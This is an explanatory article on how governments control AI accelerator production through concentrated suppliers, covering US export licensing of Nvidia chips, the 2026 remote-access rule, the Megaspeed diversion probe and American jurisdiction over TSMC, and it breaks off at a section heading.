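# Government control of AI accelerator production through its few suppliers

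## How AI accelerators are made and where governments can intervene

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known kind is Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and another is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers run tens of thousands of accelerators in data centres, and the number a company or country can obtain limits which AI systems it can train and how many people can use them. Very few firms can make these chips or the parts of them that are hardest to make, so governments that want to influence who gets advanced AI have turned to those firms. They have required licences for sales, extended their own laws to foreign factories, bargained with allies, bought shares and occasionally intervened to direct a company.

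Supplier-side control means governing a technology by acting on the firms that make it or its inputs, instead of on those who use it. How well it works depends partly on concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for the output of one production stage. It also depends on other factors, such as whether a shortage of one firm's product would hold up the rest of production and whether the government has any power over that firm.

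### Why hardware

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for governing AI through its computing hardware, or "compute". They identified four properties that they said make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI systems (data, algorithms and skilled people).

A large cluster of accelerators is hard to hide because its site needs permits and a large power connection. For example, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

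Whoever holds an AI chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Published algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can also quantify compute, whereas no comparable measure exists for an engineer's talent. They can count chips, and each chip's specification sheet lists its operations per second, memory capacity and connection speed. Regulators can write these numbers into rules. US export rules, for example, use a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP).

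The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, which Sastry and colleagues treat as strengthening the other three. If a handful of factories make all the chips, governments can count them or hold them back at those few sites. Supply is also slow to respond, since at some stages a newcomer would need decades of development and billions of dollars to match the leaders. By the paper's figures, which are now out of date, Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre GPU design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of more advanced contract manufacturing in 2020.

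The first three properties belong to the chips and will hold whoever makes them, but the industry's concentration could change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They list decoupling, in which the targets of a control build a supply chain outside it, among the ways compute governance could fail. They also warn that compute governance could threaten privacy and centralise power, and they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's proposed measures would be desirable. They argue for acting this far upstream, much as states do with uranium, because controls applied later often come too late. A finished model is a file, which a thief can copy and then run on relatively little hardware.

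### From a design to a server

Nvidia's B300, which made up 63% of the company's accelerator unit sales by the end of 2025, is a convenient chip to follow through production.

An AI accelerator begins as a design. Nvidia, an American company, owns no chip factory and pays other companies to make the chips it designs. Its engineers use specialised design software, which few companies sell. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, three firms, Cadence and Synopsys of the United States and Arm of the United Kingdom, account for more than 60% of design-software sales and 70% of the market for ready-made circuit blocks. Nvidia's own market share depends on what is counted. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 80% of the GPUs used for AI. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* also counts other kinds of accelerator, converts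 them all into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, and gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the computing power that five leading designers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents. Among the other American companies, Google shipped 976,000, and AMD and Amazon a little over 220,000 each. Huawei of China shipped 132,000.

The next step is to print the design on silicon. A foundry, a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, coats a 12-inch silicon disc called a wafer and projects the circuit pattern on to it with light, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon of Japan also make lithography machines, but the OECD notes that they have not brought EUV to market. ASML itself relies on a narrow set of suppliers. It owns 24.9% of one of them, a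 subsidiary of the German optics firm Carl Zeiss that makes parts for its machines.

TSMC uses those machines to make Nvidia's B300 on its "4 nanometre" process, at roughly $17,500 a wafer. The names of chip generations are now just labels and no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the computing. Between 50% and 85% of dies typically pass their tests at this level of manufacturing, and TSMC discards the rest.

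TSMC's dominance is beyond dispute, though its size varies with the market in view:

- Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, puts TSMC at 75% of contract chipmaking of every grade in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year before. Samsung of South Korea follows with 6%, SMIC of China with 5%, UMC of Taiwan with 4% and GlobalFoundries of the United States with 3%.
- TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) has 72.5% for the second quarter.
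- Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, draws the market more widely and expects a TSMC share of only 44% for the year.
- For the most advanced chips the OECD gives about 90%, on 2024 data, and it repeats TSMC's own claim that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology.

The last two figures matter most here, but they are also the oldest. Samsung and Intel have since brought devices of the newer 2-nanometre generation to market, both in early 2026 and before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those first devices were a phone processor and a laptop processor. The two firms can therefore make such chips, but this doesn't show that either could take over Nvidia's orders.

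Other factories make the memory. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, supply practically all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the lead in HBM is less settled than the lead in foundry work.

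Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections between them than conventional packaging would. Virtually every high-end accelerator goes through this process, and TSMC controls essentially all of the capacity. Independent packaging firms such as ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China lead in conventional packaging. A packaging failure is expensive because the manufacturer must scrap the good dies and memory already attached.

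Packaging starts about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold. After packaging, a contract manufacturer mounts the chip with many others in a server rack. Taiwan leads in this stage too. Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, claims roughly 40% of AI rack assembly worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai posts 40% sales jump on AI server demand*. The other two large Taiwanese assemblers are Wistron and Quanta, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta to sustain trillion-dollar revenue on AI server in 2026*. This stage looks less exclusive than the earlier ones, since several firms already do the same work for the same customers.

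### How much of the supply goes into accelerators

Whether there is any spare supply of an input depends on how much of it accelerators use, which suppliers' market shares don't show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, has estimated this use for the four largest American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

The companies publish almost none of the necessary numbers, so the estimate is a reconstruction. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it starts from the number of each chip sold in each quarter, which its researchers infer largely from revenue. They add chips that firms had built but not sold, including those that export controls had stranded in warehouses, and move everything back in time to the quarter in which production used the inputs. They then convert chips into inputs. For logic (the processor dies) the conversion is:

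logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

If a chip needs more than one die, "dies per wafer" here means complete sets of dies per wafer. Similar formulas give the number of packaging wafers and the dollar value of HBM. The last step is to divide each result by world supply. Logic supply is inferred from TSMC's revenue, CoWoS supply from analysts' reports of capacity, and HBM supply from suppliers' statements.

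| Input | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | about 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

The estimates are quite uncertain, but the contrast between the last row and the other two is large enough to hold despite considerable error. For most of Epoch AI's chip sales estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations that varied the uncertain quantities to see how far the shares could move, and it trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter. The estimates probably understate Google and Amazon, whose suppliers may hold stocks of memory that balance sheets don't reveal. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. TrendForce, for instance, puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%.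 This agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right, but it is weaker because the forecasters rely on many of the same company reports.

Using different assumptions, another Epoch AI estimate for 2025 found that the four designers took over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS and about 12% of logic. The logic figure is higher partly because this estimate assumes that TSMC makes the dies 16 weeks before sale, while the later work assumes 10. Capacity was growing fast, so the longer lag means dividing by a smaller supply, some 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers instead of about 3.8 million.

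Rough quarterly figures show the pressure moving from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers took 98% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% at the start of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of memory supply rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, as Nvidia moved to chips with more memory and American export controls shut out Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic in those years as a softer constraint. Phones and personal computers use the same wafers, so an accelerator designer who wanted more could outbid Apple or Qualcomm without waiting for a new factory. This has since become harder, and TrendForce found TSMC's 3-nanometre and 4/5-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026.

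### The bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input or stage whose limited supply sets the limit on total output. If every accelerator needs a fixed amount of each input, then

output = the smallest value, across all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per chip)

Take an imaginary accelerator that needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a packaging line, with these monthly supplies:

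| Input | Supply per month | Needed per chip | Chips this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 400,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,200,000 | 8 | 150,000 |
| Packaging places | 180,000 | 1 | 180,000 |

The memory supply limits the industry to 150,000 accelerators a month. If a government with power over the memory makers took a quarter of the memory stacks off the market, the remaining 900,000 would be enough for only 112,500 chips. Output would fall by a quarter, even with the same supply of logic dies and the same packaging capacity. If the government instead took a quarter of the logic dies, output would not change, because the remaining 300,000 would still be enough for 150,000 chips.

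A partial restriction on an input limits accelerator output only if it makes that input the scarcest one. But if the only packaging firm closed its lines, output would fall to zero, even if the firm had spare capacity the day before. TSMC's logic factories can therefore be a point of control even in years when logic is not the bottleneck. A designer can work around a shortage there by paying more, but has almost no other supplier if TSMC refuses the order.

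The scarce input also changes over time. If the memory makers in the example doubled their output, packaging would become the limit at 180,000 chips, and withholding a quarter of the memory would not reduce production. Epoch AI's figures show that the actual limit shifted from packaging to memory within about a year. A control that takes years to negotiate could easily take effect after the shortage it was meant to exploit has ended.

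The formula leaves several things out. Designers can change how much of each input a chip needs. Using four HBM stacks per chip instead of eight would double the number of chips that the same memory could supply, though each chip would perform somewhat worse. Waste raises the amount needed, so if one package in twenty fails, each working eight-stack chip uses up about 8.4 stacks. Stockpiles delay the effect of any cut in supply, and Chinese firms bought HBM heavily in the weeks before the American controls on it took effect. The formula also omits lithography machines, because making a chip does not use one up. Refusing to sell a foundry new EUV machines does not change this month's output, but it limits how much supply can grow next year. The same is true for memory, whose makers also need EUV machines.

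Capping output is also different from choosing who receives it, which is the purpose of most export controls. When the United States closed the Chinese market for HBM, suppliers still made the memory, and much of it went to American designers.

### Concentration and authority

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

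HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in per cent, a market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum, and a market with very many small sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. EUV lithography, with ASML alone, is a one-firm stage and scores 10,000. HBM has three firms, and the shares for the second quarter of 2026 give 50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913. Three equal firms would score 3,333. A year earlier, when SK Hynix was further ahead, the result was 4,762, so the stage became less concentrated while the number of firms stayed the same. The same sum for other stages gives:

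| Stage | Shares in per cent | HHI | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML 100 | 10,000 | OECD |
| Foundries, all grades, Q3 2026 | TSMC 75, Samsung 6, SMIC 5, UMC 4, GlobalFoundries 3 | about 5,700 | Counterpoint Research |
| Accelerator design, by computing power, Q4 2025 | Nvidia 65.5, Google 21.6, AMD 5.0, Amazon 4.9, Huawei 2.9 | about 4,800 | Voronoi |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK Hynix 50, Samsung 33, Micron 18 | about 3,900 | Counterpoint Research |

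These scores depend on how the market is defined. TSMC alone contributes 5,625 points with a 75% share, but only 1,936 with the 44% share it has under IDC's wider market definition.

The index also doesn't measure a government's legal authority over suppliers. ASML's score is 10,000 both for the Dutch government, which can forbid it to export, and for a government with no power over it. The index is calculated by firm, but authority usually applies by country. SK Hynix and Samsung both answer to Seoul, so counting them as one supplier gives South Korea about 83% of HBM and raises the index from 3,900 to about 7,200. A hundred small manufacturers in one country would score very low, yet a single export law could bind them all if officials could monitor that many companies.

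The United States is home to the four largest designers, most of the design software and one of the three memory makers. Taiwan has the leading foundry, nearly all of the advanced packaging and the largest server assemblers. South Korea has most of the memory, and the Netherlands has the EUV machines. No government can stop every stage through domestic orders, but several could stop the whole chain by shutting down the one stage they have.

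### The means of control

Governments have used, or could use, six means to turn a supplier's position into control:

- **Licence.** The state forbids the export of an item without its permission, which it can grant or refuse for each destination or customer; in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules for chips.
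- **Foreign reach of domestic law.** A government claims authority over goods made abroad because they depend on something from home, as the American foreign direct product rule does for foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology or equipment.
- **Allied agreement.** A government that lacks authority over a firm persuades the firm's own government to impose the control.
- **Conditions on subsidy.** The state helps to pay for a factory and attaches terms to the money, such as a limit on what the firm may build in other countries.
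- **Shareholding.** The state becomes an owner, with powers that run from almost none in a passive stake, which carries neither a board seat nor a right to direct the business, to a veto over specified decisions in a golden share.
- **Emergency direction.** Under a law for crises, ministers order a private firm to serve certain customers first, or block decisions of its managers, without owning any of it.

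The first three measures can cover a whole industry, and having few suppliers only makes them easier to enforce. Subsidy conditions and shareholdings bind only the firms that accept the subsidies or sell the shares, so their value depends far more on whether customers could buy from another supplier.

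## Nvidia: licensing the largest chip designer

Nvidia is American and dominates accelerator design, so the United States can control most of the trade in AI accelerators with rules written largely around one firm's products. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to require licences.

### How a licence requirement works

Whether Nvidia may ship a chip abroad depends on the chip's power, its destination, the customer and the policy that officials follow when they review the application. BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its speed:

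TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another number format.

The rules sort destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules cover the buyer's home country as well as the delivery address, so a seller still needs a licence if a company based in China buys accelerators for a building in another country. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

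Nvidia must also ask who the customer is. Anyone supplying controlled items to an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence, and some uses require one whenever the exporter has "knowledge" of them. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Officials meet few of these customers, so they depend on the exporter to question them and record their answers.

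Once Nvidia applies for a license, the review policy often determines the outcome. Officials refuse by default under a presumption of denial, but weigh each application under case-by-case review. BIS can open or close a market by switching between the two policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

### Chips designed to the limit

The controls on China began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia reduced their data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second, left their TPP unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

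BIS then dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. This was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power from many small unrestricted chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the change as an effort to close loopholes. Under the new rule, a chip of moderate density needed a licence if its TPP was at least 2,400, and a chip with a density of 3.2 or more needed one if its TPP was at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

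| Chip | TPP | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Made for China; licence required since 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Made for China; licence required since 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Made for China; licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

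A designer can see from a published limit exactly what it may sell, and Nvidia twice built chips to fit. Because one designer dominated the market, officials had to follow only one company's products and could easily see the workarounds. BIS still took about a year to respond to the A800 and H800, and longer to respond to the H20.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government changed course in July, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. The government received no shares and no say in either company.

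The legal basis for this arrangement was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. But Nvidia had just regained a market and had little reason to sue. It told investors later that month that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

Chinese regulators advised state-backed buyers against the H20 in August 2025, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended that October. Fifteen per cent of that would be about $7.5 million.

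### The H200 and the 25% charge

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to selected Chinese customers, with a charge of 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the detailed terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of roughly 20,900, is just below the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed it.

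To qualify, Nvidia must certify that its exports will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. It must also certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and Nvidia must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each batch, in the United States, to confirm that the chips match their description.

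BIS expected the new policy to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine one by one. The small number reflects how few companies sell such chips.

The 25% charge has a separate legal basis from the licence. Trump imposed it in January 2026 as an import duty under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the duty applies only if they pass through the United States on the way to China. The BIS rule ensures that they do by limiting case-by-case review to exports from the United States. A direct shipment from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. A court might yet consider whether a duty on goods imported only for re-export is in effect an export tax.

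Licences did not quickly lead to deliveries. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the chips to be imported.

### Selling or refusing

Supporters of managed sales argue that selling to China earns money for Nvidia, and now for the US Treasury, and slows China's shift to its own chips.

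Nvidia's sales to China were once large, at about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in its 2025 financial year. But extra sales there are worth less to Nvidia when it can't make enough accelerators for its other customers. High-bandwidth memory was scarce by the end of 2025, so an H200 for China would often have used memory that could have gone into a chip for another customer. Tom's Hardware cites supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia had already given H200 production lower priority than more profitable orders from American cloud companies and allied governments. During such a shortage, the government gains new income from the duty, but Nvidia mostly replaces one buyer with another.

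The argument about substitution is better supported. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, worked harder on their own accelerators after 2022. A manager at SuperCloud, a Chinese cloud provider, said that training leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia's chips, and many developers write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software. Every H200 sold could help keep those developers on CUDA. American officials seem to have reasoned this way when they allowed the H200 and held back newer designs.

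But sales can have this effect only if the Chinese government lets Nvidia's chips displace domestic ones, and it has shown little sign of doing so. It steered buyers away from the H20 while the United States was allowing sales. When the H200 became available, regulators considered making companies buy Chinese accelerators as a condition of importing it. If Chinese makers can sell every chip they produce, imports add to the country's computing power without displacing domestic chips.

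The argument for refusal is about that added power. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, so the 200,000 chips in the example above would equal more than 1.3 million H20s. They would be one generation behind Nvidia's best but still able to train large modern models. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were keen to place large orders, which suggests that domestic chips did not meet their needs. On this evidence, sales would reliably give China more compute, but their effect on Chinese chipmaking is doubtful. But refusal gives Chinese buyers a stronger reason to support Huawei, and it did not stop Chinese companies from using accelerators they did not own.

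### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as American controls tightened, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The chips stayed outside China, and the rules did not clearly forbid the rental. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

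The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a change of policy in mid-November 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of holding back tighter controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China.

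The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to a subsidiary of such a company. The bureau reviews applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, do not trigger the requirement. The rule calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires.

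"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For the H100, and for the H200, which has the same TPP, the conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A Chinese customer could therefore rent at most 757 such chips without exceeding the limit. The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. These chips would fill roughly 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw just under a megawatt at 10.2 kilowatts each. A cluster of this size is much harder to detect from permits and power bills than one of 20,000 accelerators. The customer could rent even fewer chips if they were newer, because each has a higher TPP.

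The limit is strict by recent standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it.

BIS expected that operators might split a large order among several buildings, so it counts linked data centres that share work as one. A customer could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would suit a company serving a finished model to users, since separate sites can answer separate requests. Training a single large model is harder to divide across sites, so the rule probably restricts training more than everyday use.

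The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand begins renting to a Chinese company two years after it bought its servers, BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the hardware within Thailand, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

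A separate rule now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will go on to forbidden users. US-based companies and subsidiaries of American parents can receive the chips without a licence if the supplier reports each month on the parties, product, quantity and destination. This exemption applies only to the five-country rule, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips for its ordinary customers without a licence but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese company.

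Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exemption for pre-approved companies. The lists may differ only in which countries they count, since the rule also restored older requirements for other groups of countries. The rule tightens the checks that foundries make on foreign chip designers as well.

The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, although BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. Its legal basis is uncertain. Congress has not enacted the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given the agency authority over cloud computing, and WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule. BIS now also claims that its 2023 rule already applied to rentals in which a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's capacity.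 It wants companies that broke the 2023 rule in this way to report themselves.

BIS could act without the host countries' agreement because the chips fall under American jurisdiction. But the host governments can get information that Washington can't. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. China's foreign ministry called the BIS rule economic coercion.

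### Megaspeed and the supplier as police officer

Companies do most of the work of enforcing these rules. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Nvidia knows its customers better than officials do, but it earns money from every sale.

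Investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips in large numbers, diverted restricted chips to China. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint account on 17 November, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

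Other parts of the story are allegations or remain in dispute:

- Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted investigators. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a different reason, a request from the Justice Department.
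- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, claims that Megaspeed went on buying chips after Nvidia had put it on the list, according to HeadTopics' *US Investigates Megaspeed Over Nvidia Export Violations*.
- Senator Maria Cantwell accuses Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, including a classified one in May 2026, and Bessent has said that several agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, as UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports.

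Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No one had reported charges against it or Nvidia by 11 November, and Singapore is conducting its own investigation.

The undisputed facts alone are a reason not to leave enforcement to the supplier. Commerce suspected Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia stopped selling to it only after investigators asked for records in 2025. Nvidia's dominance helped the investigators, since one request could cover both direct and indirect sales of most of the chips in question. But a "no sell" list is a private decision that binds only Nvidia. Accelerators also reach customers inside servers that other companies assemble and resell, and those companies can keep supplying a customer Nvidia has dropped. An Entity List designation would bind them as well as Nvidia. If McGuire is right about the later purchases, resale is one possible explanation for them.

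Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after press reports about his ties to a Megaspeed executive. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Huang said he would cooperate with Nvidia's independent investigation into the national-security concerns. His resignation does not prove that Nvidia sold anything improperly, but it exposes a weakness in relying on a company's own checks, because the people who run them report to managers who may have reasons to keep a customer.

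Diversion extends well beyond one company. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. According to an indictment reported by dpa-AFX, smugglers in one case used hair dryers to loosen serial-number labels, then stuck the labels on dummy servers so that the real machines would not be missed.

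### Location verification

A chip that could report its own position would make the dummy-server trick much harder. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates where a GPU is, partly from the time that signals take to travel. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres from the server, so it can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip, so each chip needs a secure digital identity.

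The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require location verification in advanced chips for export within six months of enactment. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and it has a counterpart in the House of Representatives. If the outgoing Congress passes neither bill before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. BIS has not used its existing powers to require location verification. Its conditions for H200 licences include laboratory tests and customer checks but no location check.

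Mandatory verification might also make Nvidia's chips harder to sell in China. The Chinese internet regulator has asked whether Nvidia's software amounts to a back door. Nvidia denies this and says it can't switch off chips remotely. Verification also wouldn't solve the problem that led to the November rule, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same position whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

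## TSMC: American rules for a foreign manufacturer

TSMC is a Taiwanese company and does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. The United States can still decide which customers TSMC may supply with advanced chips, because TSMC makes those chips with American machines and software.

### How American law follows a Taiwanese chip

Under an older test, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. A chip from Taiwan normally falls below that share because it contains few American parts. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how the product was made. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS can claim authority over an item made entirely abroad, with no American content, if its maker relied on an American design, American design software or equipment designed in the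 United States.

Suppose a Chinese company orders an accelerator from TSMC. TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it if three conditions hold:

1. The chip is of a controlled kind, which for accelerators depends mainly on TPP and performance density.
2. The chip is a "direct product" of listed American technology or software, or comes from a factory with at least one essential machine that is itself such a product.
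3. The destination or a party to the deal falls under the rule.

TSMC can't realistically avoid the condition about tools. Its factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to deposit and etch layers and to inspect wafers. One essential American machine is enough to trigger the condition, so replacing most of them would not help. TSMC's customers also depend on design software from Cadence and Synopsys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) describes making chips above the American performance limits without such tools as "extremely challenging".

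BIS has widened the other two conditions in stages. It added versions of the rule for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022 and strengthened the version for companies on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. A year later it added the same test of the buyer's home country that applies to Nvidia's exports, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A covered chip also stays under American jurisdiction after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, The National Law Review notes.

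### What a foundry risks by refusing

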